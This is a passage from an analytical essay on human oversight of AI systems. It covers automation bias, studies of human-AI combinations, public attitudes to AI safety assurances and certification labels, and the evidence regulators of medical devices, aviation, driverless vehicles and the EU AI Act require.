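Catching absurd results requires less of the overseer, who doesn't need to study every case. They have to notice that a car is heading for a river, or that a benefits office is demanding a million pounds from a pensioner, and be able to stop it. In the pensioner's case, a simple rule that blocks demands above a certain amount might work just as well.

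Responsibility is another reason to want human oversight, but it doesn't require a person who is more accurate than the machine or who sees the case beforehand. A named doctor who must answer for a mistake would be enough, as would a manager who hears appeals. Better performance wouldn't remove this demand, since somebody would still have to answer for the remaining errors. The Danish result gives this reason some support, because every system in that experiment was at least as accurate as a physician.

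Human oversight can meet one of these demands while appearing to meet them all. For example, an official who approves 500 of a machine's decisions a day gives the public somebody to blame, but probably understands few of the cases and may not notice an absurd decision.

### Letting people adjust the machine

People may also like having some control regardless of what they do with it. In the later experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants used nine facts about each of a set of real high school students to estimate how the student had ranked on a maths test. A statistical model also estimated the rankings, and the researchers told everyone that it was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

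In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model over their own estimates when they couldn't change the model's estimates. When they could adjust each of the model's estimates by up to ten points, 76% chose it. The second experiment, with 816 people, varied how large an adjustment they could make.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share choosing the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
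|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 points | 68% | 1.33 points |
| 5 points | 71% | 2.61 points |
| 10 points | 71% | 5.00 points |

People were almost as likely to choose the model when they could adjust its estimates by two points as when they could adjust them by ten, even though two points is a tiny correction to a model that is typically off by 17.5. A further study found the same effect with human estimates. Letting people adjust by up to five points raised the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's estimates from 21% to 41%.

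Adjusting the model's estimates did not generally make them more accurate. In a third experiment, the researchers assigned 818 people to different methods for a first round. People who could change the model's estimates freely made larger errors than people who had to accept them. In the second round, participants chose their own method. The average error was 18.2 points with the unchanged model, 17.9 with adjustments of up to ten points, 20.3 with free adjustment and 24.5 for people working alone.

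Control can still improve accuracy overall by persuading more people to use a good model. Suppose 32% of people use the unchanged model and the rest work alone. With the second-round errors, the average error is 0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5 = 22.5 points. If the chance to adjust the model raises use to 76%, the average falls to 19.5. This benefit would disappear if adjustments raised the model's error to about 21.8 points. These calculations combine two experiments, so they only illustrate the effect.

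The same mechanism would presumably lead people to use a bad model. The participants' enthusiasm barely depended on how much they could correct the model, which suggests that an override button might reassure people even if it could prevent very few accidents. The reassurance also seems to last. After the first round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. However, oversight may reassure patients less, because most would have to rely on a doctor's control, whereas these participants controlled the estimates themselves.

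A tight limit on adjustments works well when the overseer knows nothing that the model doesn't. It would not have helped the Nevada nurse who saw a dialysis catheter and had to refuse the fluids altogether. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may sometimes improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks.

### Whether overseers catch mistakes

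Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine when making a decision. People may act on a wrong output despite evidence against it, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The second mistake is a particular problem with alarms and guards. Someone who reviews only the requests an AI guard has blocked will never see the harmful ones it let through.

People don't always defer to machines more than to other people. In two experiments, participants judging teachers were given a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, they more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. A reviewer with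 this bias would let through some of the unfair decisions that human review is supposed to stop. The bias did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits. The civil servants were also no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert.

The broadest evidence on performance is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In over 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combinations did considerably better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

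The respondents who wanted both an AI and a human to read their scans were right if the alternative was a human alone. But Quinnipiac's question assumed that the AI was more accurate, and in experiments where that was true, the AI and a person together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When people identified fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. When people classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

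Arithmetic makes a good machine hard to improve on, too. Let *m* be the share of cases the machine gets right, *c* the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. The combination is then right in a share

*m*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *m*)*c*

of cases. This is higher than *m* only if

*c*/*w* > *m*/(1 − *m*).

To improve on a machine that is right 73% of the time, a reviewer must correct a share of its errors more than 2.7 times as large as the share of its right answers they spoil. If the machine is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19, so a reviewer who spoils only 2% of right answers would have to correct more than 38% of the errors to improve accuracy. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every hundred pictures, so good oversight is possible.

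But average accuracy can understate an overseer's value, because some errors are much worse than others. If correcting an error prevents 20 times as much harm as spoiling a right answer causes, the required ratio for the 95% machine falls from 19 to just under one. An overseer who makes a machine slightly less accurate but prevents an occasional disaster may be well worth having. Most of the experiments measured accuracy or something similar, so they are poor evidence about rare disasters. Their results also varied widely, and the AI systems they used are now old. Newer AI is often better than the person checking it, which on this evidence makes useful oversight harder.

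In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and, drawing on research of this kind, found two flaws. People mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, and the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms. The public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the official who was supposed to catch it instead of on the agency or the software vendor.

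This criticism most weakens responsibility as a reason for human oversight, though that had seemed the easiest reason to satisfy. It makes little sense to hold an official responsible for an error they could not realistically have caught, and the people who could have prevented it may escape blame.

### What an overseer needs

Overseers do sometimes catch mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect with the help of a computed risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding the system required a supervisor's approval. This was probably because they also had the report itself and other information about the family. Defenders of human oversight can therefore reply that it works when overseers have enough time, competence, authority and independent information.

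According to research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance. Reviewing alarms can take an enormous amount of work when danger is rare. The imaginary guard that screened a million requests raised 10,094 alarms, all but 95 of them false. At two minutes each, one person would need more than eight full working weeks to review them. A driver who supervises a self-driving car, by contrast, has nothing to do for hours and then very little time to react. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels over 50 metres in two seconds.

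Competence here means skill at the task rather than familiarity with the machine. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of people who used AI daily said they understood the basics of how it works, compared with 59% of all respondents. Yet daily users judged only 49% of statements about AI correctly, compared with 48% for all respondents. Experience with a product may make overseers more confident without making them better at spotting its errors.

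Authority means that the overseer can reject the output without too much difficulty or penalty. The nurse in Nevada refused to follow the sepsis protocol, but the treatment changed only after a doctor stepped in. Accountability may also help, since some research has found that it reduces automation bias. A nurse who must give reasons whether she follows or ignores an alert has a motive to examine the patient. If the hospital demands reasons only when she ignores it, following the alert becomes the safe choice for her career.

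Independent information may be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose an AI misses 5% of tumours and a radiologist misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated and either can order further tests, together they miss only 1%. If the radiologist always accepts the AI's opinion, they miss 5%, the same as the AI alone. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's estimate first ended up 8.2 points away from it on average, compared with 18.7 points for people who didn't see it. Staying closer to the model helped them because it was better than they were, but it would also make them worse at noticing its mistakes. The doctors in Xu's experiment likewise deferred more when they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis. A hospital could ask radiologists to record an opinion first, but this would use some of the time the AI was meant to save.

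Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. This seems better than only requiring a person to be present. A hospital could get some of the evidence by running a drill with deliberately wrong alerts and counting how many errors the staff corrected and how many correct answers they changed to wrong ones. These counts would give it the *c* and *w* of the formula.

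If AI is better at some cases and people at others, dividing the work between them may be the most accurate arrangement. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The combinations did slightly better on average than either alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With scans, dividing the work could mean that no radiologist looks at the ones an AI classifies as healthy with high confidence. Those patients would have their scans read by AI alone, an option that only 3% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose.

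## Which safety assurances the public finds credible

Patients whose scans no radiologist reads would need some other reason to believe that the machine is safe. A hospital could tell them that the software had passed safety tests, that a regulator had approved it or that outside experts had audited it. Few patients could check any of these claims. In studies of which claims reassure people, who did the checking often matters at least as much as what the checks involved, so people may be judging the organisation that did the checking rather than the machine.

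### The words that reassure

The British government uses the term "AI assurance" for measuring whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling people the result. It hired Thinks Insight & Strategy to find out what the public thinks of the vocabulary. The resulting report, *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), describes online focus groups with 35 people, each of whom attended two 90-minute sessions a week apart. None had heard of AI assurance, but they quickly understood it by comparing it to car safety tests and school inspections. They then discussed particular terms, usually in connection with one use of AI, such as driverless cars or lesson planning.

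| Term | How reassuring | What participants made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | High | Clear, and about the danger they had in mind |
| Validation | High | An official check by somebody independent |
| Risk assessment | High | Familiar from work, though some asked who would do it |
| Legally compliant | High | The law would back them up if something went wrong |
| Performance testing | Medium | Something companies do to improve their own products |
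| Impact assessment | Medium | A check that the AI works, probably by its maker |
| Audit | Medium | Thorough and regular, but short on detail |
| Formal verification | Low | Jargon, with no hint of how anyone verifies safety |
| Bias audit | Low | Jargon, and hard to picture |
| Conformity assessment | Low | Jargon, and unclear what the AI must conform to |
| Trusted third party | Low | Perhaps an independent body, perhaps just a business |

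Formal verification is in one respect the strongest method in the table, because engineers prove mathematically that software has some property in every situation the proof covers, whereas testers can only try a limited number of situations. Engineers might prove, for example, that a car's software never accelerates while its sensors report an obstacle ahead. One participant complained, "They're saying something but it means nothing". Others said that all cars need formal verification, apparently thinking of ordinary official approval. They were reacting to an unfamiliar phrase, so we can't tell from the low rating how they would respond to a proof that someone had explained. Thinks Insight & Strategy believes the term could reassure people if it came with more detail.

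Even people who understood the method might have reason to want a different assurance. A car could satisfy the proof about obstacles and still hit a cyclist its sensors missed. A passenger mostly wants to know how often the car crashes, which the proof doesn't establish.

The middling rating for performance testing is more awkward, because the FDA relied on measured performance when it cleared the sepsis alarm. Participants thought that companies tested performance for their own benefit and that a product could perform better without being safer. A company could presumably gain credibility just by presenting the same figures under the heading "safety testing".

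Terms about fairness did badly for a different reason. Most participants did not see bias as a risk of AI, although some ethnic minority participants and some who knew more about the technology did. Others doubted that biased humans could check a machine for bias. People seem to find an assurance credible when it addresses a harm they already imagine, and most participants imagined an injury or a wrong diagnosis. A bank whose model treats some applicants unfairly might therefore face little public demand for an audit that would reveal this.

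### Who does the checking

Participants cared at least as much about who assessed an AI system as about how it was assessed. They did not think developers could evaluate their own products, because developers profit from approving them. They wanted an independent body with technical expertise, and for healthcare they suggested the NHS or the British Medical Association. Some thought the government should have a role in certification, while others doubted its competence.

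This preference for independent checks affected how participants rated the terms. "Validation" did well partly because the explanation they read mentioned an independent check. If the explanation of formal verification had also mentioned one, the gap between the two might have been smaller. "Trusted third party" suggests an independent check, but participants couldn't tell who the third party was. Of the kinds of certification described, they liked "an AI product developed by a certified AI company" least because they assumed the company would do the checks itself.

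Once people trusted the assessor, most had little interest in what it did. They compared AI certification to the lion stamped on British eggs and to the mark of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, though they weren't sure how the authority evaluates a firm. They also used cues that have nothing to do with assessment, such as a familiar brand or a well-made website. Several assumed that face recognition on phones must be safe because companies like Apple would have tested it.

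None of this settled participants' doubts about driverless cars. They understood safety testing best in that context, but knowing that a car had passed its tests did not convince them that it was safe. One man imagined a glitch on the motorway, and many said they would first want to see other people using the cars. Waiting makes some sense, given Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that test-driving alone can't prove a car safe, but not everyone can wait, because somebody has to ride first.

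Safety assurances also can't address objections that aren't about safety. Some participants, for example, disliked AI in healthcare and teaching because they expected it to replace human contact.

A study of 35 people can suggest why a term puts people off, but it can't establish how common the reaction is. Even with a random sample, which this was not, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The report also doesn't give the number of people who found each term reassuring, so "high" and "low" seem to be the researchers' summaries of the discussion. People in a group also influence each other. Because the researchers tied terms to particular uses, we can't fully separate the reaction to "bias audit" from the reaction to AI in schools. The researchers warn that participants asked for more detail only after long discussion, and that participants happily use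 products such as Alexa without it.

### What a label adds and leaves out

Participants liked certification because it spared them the details. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) measured how much a label changes stated trust. They interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 Swiss adults, matched to the population by age and gender. Each survey respondent chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). Respondents rated their trust in both systems from 0 to 100, learned about a certification label, and then rated both again, this time assuming each had earned the label.

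The label raised average trust from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose from 53 to 61 for high-stakes uses and from 72 to 76 for low-stakes ones. Both increases were larger for high-stakes uses, but people still trusted a labelled system in a high-stakes use less than an unlabelled one in a low-stakes use. This is consistent with the British participants' reluctance to ride in a certified car.

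The design probably exaggerates the effect. Every respondent rated the systems before and after reading about a label, so many could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The study had no control group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label. The Swiss Digital Initiative, which owns the label, paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey sample, although the researchers were otherwise independent of it.

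*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), however, cites two studies, from 2008 and 2024, that found no effect of labels on trust. It also describes the idea of a "tipping point", above which a label no longer helps because the system already seems trustworthy enough. This could explain why the Swiss label helped less with music recommendations than with loans.

The Swiss label covers 35 criteria in four categories: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. The reliability criteria include things like keeping the service running. Some interviewees noticed that the label doesn't show how often the AI is right. One said she would want to know that it had been correct 99% of the time "rather than 80%". Others worried that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust".

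The survey gives some support to this worry. Although 71% of respondents said the label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, only 55% agreed that it addressed their concerns about AI. So at least 15% expected the label to make them more accepting without agreeing that it addressed their concerns. Some of them may have reasoned, sensibly, that a company willing to undergo one audit is probably careful in other ways, but that is weak evidence about whether a diagnosis is correct.

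People can also misread what a label covers. Eleven of the 12 interviewees indicated that the security criteria matched what they had in mind, compared with only two for "fair user interaction". A missing voluntary label is also hard to interpret, because the company may have failed the audit or never applied. Scharowski and colleagues suggest that labels include performance measures or appear alongside them.

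### What the polls ask, and about whom

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI developers "to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The question's wording leaves unclear what has to be independent, so a company could test its own model against a standard that somebody else wrote. The British focus groups would probably have disliked that arrangement.

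A Gallup survey asked who should test AI systems before their release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% chose independent experts, 48% chose the government and 37% chose each company. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* also cites polling in which Americans preferred testing by independent experts over direct testing by the government.

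Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,690 US adults, found that 89% supported requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". The same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports little difference between the parties, with 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans supporting independent review.

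But respondents had to support or oppose these proposals and couldn't say they were unsure. The survey also asked about a real case, a dispute between the US government and Anthropic over the safety of a new model. It asked, "If you had to pick, who do you trust more to determine whether the ..." and did not offer independent experts as an option. Thirty percent chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

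The contrast suggests that some of the support for independent evaluators is for an ideal. A real evaluator has funders and perhaps a reputation with one political party, so people might trust it less than they trust "independent experts" in general. Companies that call for outside review probably won't get much credit for it either. Only 9% of Verasight's respondents thought that AI companies propose regulation mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they do it mainly to benefit themselves.

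*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted for RAND in March and April 2025. Nearly half (48%) gave the highest possible rating to the importance of having the most capable AI systems "monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity", though there is little reason to object to a responsible entity. Asked "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?", respondents most often answered "none of the above". More than half of the other answers were for multinational partnerships or partnerships between government and business.

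The researchers treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also mean that the respondent distrusted every institution on the list. That would be a bigger problem for anyone setting up an oversight body. The question is also about running AI systems, and a respondent might want a company to run a model but someone else to check it.

Still, the survey shows how concern about safety goes with the choice of institution. Sargent and colleagues fitted a model that predicts each person's choice from their other answers, age, sex and income. For each extra point (out of ten) that someone gave to the importance of monitoring, the logarithm of their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by 0.208. For private firms it fell by 0.097. The difference is 0.305 a point, so someone who rated monitoring five points higher had

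e^(5 × 0.305) ≈ 4.6

times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership instead of a private firm. People who worried about China leading in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

Fathom's *AI Governance* seems to contradict the evidence that people distrust companies. When Fathom asked Americans whom they trust to govern AI, 71% trusted independent experts, 61% tech companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials. Quinnipiac, however, found that only 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Where companies rank clearly depends on the wording, perhaps partly because "tech companies" reminds people of products they like, while "leaders of AI companies" reminds them of particular billionaires. Experts came first in Gallup's ranking as well as Fathom's, though Fathom itself argues for giving outside experts a larger role in AI oversight.

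Law features more prominently in British polls. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% of 3,513 UK residents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey, the Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2023). When asked who should be responsible for making sure that AI is used safely, respondents to the 2023 survey most often chose an independent regulator (41%). CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports a more recent Ada Lovelace Institute poll in which 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers.

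These respondents were predicting how they would feel, and an actual law might not make them more comfortable. In the focus groups, "legally compliant" was one of the most reassuring terms, yet some participants doubted that Britain had finished writing its AI laws, and others expected companies to find ways around them. An unsafe product can also be legal if the law requires little.

People in all three countries are reluctant to let a company vouch for itself, but they differ over whether the government is a good alternative. When Scharowski's team asked Swiss respondents who should award a label, 49% named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. Americans tend to put independent experts well ahead of the government. An assessor that reassures the Swiss might therefore not reassure Americans, even if it used the same tests.

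### Openness and good intentions

In one experiment, a company's openness and apparent good intentions increased trust far more than its technology did. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, showed 600 people in Singapore descriptions of imaginary AI companies that varied in five features, each with three levels. After 13 practice descriptions, each participant graded 27 more. A company with the worst level of every feature received an average grade of about 2.9. The table gives the estimated gain from improving one feature at a time.

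| Feature of the company | Gain in grade |
|---|---|
| Gives full explanations of how its AI works | 1.82 |
| Has a vision of the benefits for society and uses customers' feedback | 1.52 |
| Follows international standards instead of its own | 0.62 |
| Follows national standards instead of its own | 0.47 |
| Trains its AI on a large amount of public data instead of a small amount | 0.43 |
| Makes AI that can handle a variety of complex environments | 0.14 |

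On these figures, a company that explains itself and listens to customers would get about 6.2, even if it were the worst possible in every other respect. One that follows international standards and makes the most adaptable AI would get only about 3.6 if it explained nothing and ignored its customers. Outside standards did help, and national ones provided about three-quarters of the benefit of international ones. This suggests people cared more about whether someone outside the company had set the standard than about how widely it applied.

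The researchers defined the last feature, "reliability", as the range of environments in which the technology can do its job. Even the worst company's AI worked in standard environments, and no description mentioned accidents or error rates, so the results don't show that people are indifferent to whether AI works. Prissé and colleagues suggest that participants assumed the technology would be good enough for their own limited needs. The Danish experiment on medical AI had a similar problem, since every system in it was at least as good as a physician. Neither experiment tested whether people would accept more injuries from a more candid company.

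The large effect of transparency also comes from a single sentence, which told participants that the company "provides full explanations". They never saw an explanation. The researchers chose this feature partly because they thought lay people would care whether some authority could understand and validate the technology, not whether they could understand it themselves. If participants read it that way, the result is further evidence that people rely on others to check the technology. But any company can make this claim, and the experiment gave participants no reason to doubt it.

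The researchers left certification out of the design because experts had told them it had little practical meaning yet. They recruited participants through Telegram groups, and many were probably students.

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 vary the kind of assurance while keeping the system the same. The one on robo-advisers (programs that give investment advice) is about formal verification. Its subtitle raises the possibility that verification is "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior", so surveys of stated trust might miss an effect on what people do. Wang and colleagues compared explanations, error rates and other protections for job seekers, but did not vary who assessed the system. A more useful experiment would tell different nurses that the same sepsis alarm is backed by a government certificate, an audit by outside experts, the hospital's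 own trial results or only the company's word. It should also include some bad alarms, to check whether an impressive assurance makes nurses follow those too.

### A division of labour, or a seal in place of safety

Most people rely on someone else's judgement when they take a medicine or board a plane, and they can't reasonably be expected to check its safety themselves. By the same reasoning, it is sensible for lay people to ask who vouches for an AI system. This could also help careful companies. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that companies that invest heavily in safety can't reliably distinguish their products from those of companies that only claim to be responsible. A trusted assessor would let buyers see the difference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise presents outside audits as an answer to "safety-washing" (empty claims about safety).

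The opposing view is that people respond to the seal itself and stop wondering whether the product is safe. The difference between the two depends on how well the assessor separates good systems from bad ones. Let *q* be the share of systems that are safe, *a* the share of safe systems that get the seal and *b* the share of unsafe ones that get it. The probability that a system with the seal is safe is

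*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

Suppose half of all systems are safe. If a strict assessor passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, a system with its seal has a 90% chance of being safe. If a lax assessor passes 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones, that chance is only 54%, barely above the 50% for systems overall. An assessor that checks only something unrelated to safety passes safe and unsafe systems equally often, so its seal leaves the chance at 50%.

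Lay people's questions are only indirectly relevant to *b*. People ask whether the assessor profits from approving the product, and they're right to, because that profit is a common reason for passing bad products. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. The agencies were separate companies, but the sellers of the investments paid them. Interviewees in the Swiss study wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they audit, which would rule out that arrangement.

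An independent assessor may still lack the skill to find a fault. The British participants wanted expertise as well as independence, but they had no obvious way to recognise expertise and could easily mistake a well-designed logo for evidence of it. Even an independent expert may examine the wrong thing. An encryption specialist, for example, could award the Swiss label for security without learning anything about whether a diagnosis is right.

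The people in these studies are fairly good at spotting a conflict of interest but much worse at noticing what nobody tested, though a few Swiss interviewees saw without prompting that the label had no accuracy figure. It seems reasonable to rely on assessors in general, but the evidence doesn't justify treating every reassuring label as a sign of safety. A label for a sepsis alarm would be more useful if it included the share of septic patients that the alarm flagged, the share of its flags that were false, and who measured them. Most patients would probably ignore the figures, but a journalist or a rival company could check them, which would make it harder to award the label carelessly.

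People can also learn whether to trust an assessor from its track record, if its mistakes come to light. When eggs with a quality mark make people ill, doctors and inspectors have a good chance of tracing the cause, and hospitals can count the patients a certified sepsis alarm misses. An assessor's mistakes are much harder to detect when it certifies a general-purpose model whose worst possible harms have never happened. It could approve dangerous models for years before anybody found out, and during that time its seal might reassure people as much as the lion mark on eggs does.

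## What regulators accept as evidence of safety

People who are reassured by official approval assume that the regulator asked for good evidence. A regulator can ask how a system reaches its outputs, how well it performs, how its maker builds and monitors it, who oversees it in use, or what an outside assessor found, and most ask for a mixture of these. For machines whose failure could kill someone, regulators rely mainly on evidence of how well the machine performs and how it is built and monitored. Explanations of its outputs matter less than opinion surveys might suggest.

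### Medical devices

In the United States, the evidence a manufacturer needs depends on its device's route to market. For the riskiest devices, the FDA must find reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before it grants premarket approval. The sepsis alarm took an easier route, 510(k), which requires only substantial equivalence to an existing device. A third route, De Novo, is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. These routes generally don't require the manufacturer to explain individual outputs. 510(k) also doesn't usually require proof that a device improves patients' outcomes, although such proof would best answer Hatherley and colleagues' doubts about unexplained systems.

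*Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), from the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts, advises manufacturers to tell users about a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A manufacturer can follow this advice with a model that nobody can interpret, but it has to disclose how often the model is wrong.

In one case, US law accepts an explanation in place of performance data. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. The developer does not have to submit performance figures to the FDA. This exemption makes sense if doctors who can see the basis for a recommendation will catch its mistakes. Xu's experiment only weakly supports this assumption,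 because explanations did not clearly help the doctors resist bad advice.

Software also changes after the FDA has cleared it. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which discourages frequent improvement. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how manufacturers can avoid repeated applications. The FDA can authorise specified future changes as part of the original application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI Enabled Device*, 2024). The manufacturer lists the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks and benefits. For example, the maker of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it on each new hospital's records, test the new version on patients whose records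 were not used in training, and release it only if it meets agreed thresholds. A change outside the plan may still need a new application. The guidance also covers labelling, so users should be able to find out that the software may change (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

A great deal depends on the test in the plan. Suppose a new version passes if its detection rate is no more than *d* percentage points below that of the previous version. After *k* updates, an alarm that started at a rate of *s* could have fallen to

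*s* − *kd*

without ever failing. With the cleared alarm's rate of 79.4% and a margin of two points, five updates could take it down to 69.4%. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this slow decline. Few patients would think to ask which comparison the manufacturer used, but it could matter more to them than an explanation of any single alert.

### Aviation

Aviation regulators approve a design and then make sure that each aircraft matches it. This doesn't work for a system that keeps learning in service, because two initially identical aircraft could behave differently a year later, and a test of one would no longer be good evidence about the other. *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), therefore distinguishes "learned" AI, which stops training before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues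 to change. The FAA intends to proceed step by step, gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. A 2024 concept paper by European regulators similarly covered only models that have finished learning before approval. The FDA's change plans are a compromise that lets software keep improving, but only in tested steps.

The FAA's roadmap also advises against personifying AI, an unusual example of a regulator explicitly guarding against a lay intuition about machine minds. In aviation, engineers specify what equipment must do, while people hold responsibilities, and talking about a machine as if it were a crew member confuses the two.

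EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives explanation a larger role. Its concept paper separates explanations for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators from those for pilots and air traffic controllers, and neither kind is for passengers. An investigator may spend months working out why a system misjudged a runway, but a pilot with ten seconds to avoid another aircraft needs to know where it is and which way to turn. A full account of the system's reasoning would dangerously distract the pilot.

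EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency would classify systems by how much authority they have and adjust its requirements to how badly a failure could affect safety. Explainability is one element, along with technical robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight. In slides from November 2025, EASA also moved overreliance on AI into its work on human factors, the study of how people and equipment behave together. These are still proposals, and a second set will have to connect them to existing aviation rules.

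### Road vehicles

Road regulators have gone furthest in adopting a human standard. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is free from unreasonable risk. According to UN News (2026), they also need an audited system for managing safety throughout a vehicle's life, credible test methods, continuous monitoring on the road and a device that records safety data. The regulation is expected to come into force in early 2027.

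Britain is writing its own safety principles for automated vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The draft in the Department for Transport's public consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), would set the standard equal to careful and competent drivers, not above them. The department considers this stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the final principles should go before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The wider rules for self-driving vehicles should follow in the second half of that year.

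The ten draft principles mostly describe good driving. A vehicle should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and take particular care around cyclists and pedestrians. The principles set no numerical target, such as a percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department explains that early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, that some police forces' crash records are unreliable, and that ministers must decide whether to authorise a vehicle before its crash figures exist. It cites a study of 56.7 million driverless miles by the American company Waymo, in which the cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but warns that other companies' vehicles may not do as well.

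These are good reasons for not waiting for crash statistics, but judging a car by its driving style can miss failures that a competent human driver would be very unlikely to make. The department argues that if a vehicle behaves like careful and competent drivers, self-driving vehicles as a group will be as safe as those drivers. Driving examiners can make a similar inference about people because someone who handles a busy roundabout well will almost certainly recognise a child in a dinosaur costume, whereas a machine that handles the roundabout perfectly might not. Dreyfuss and Raux found that lay people made mistaken inferences of this kind about ChatGPT, and officials following the draft principles could do the same.

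The rest of the British framework reduces the danger. Developers can submit evidence from roads and also from simulations and test tracks, where they can stage rare situations. Ministers must also report every year on how the whole fleet has performed, so crash figures will eventually count as evidence, but only after drivers and pedestrians have shared the roads with the cars for some time.

### The EU AI Act

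The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest general requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or running a power grid. Others are products, or safety components of products, already regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I. These include many medical devices.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them) to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, include information that helps to explain the output. A hospital with a sepsis alarm must therefore receive performance figures, warnings and any available explanation, but Article 13 does not require anyone to give these to patients directly.

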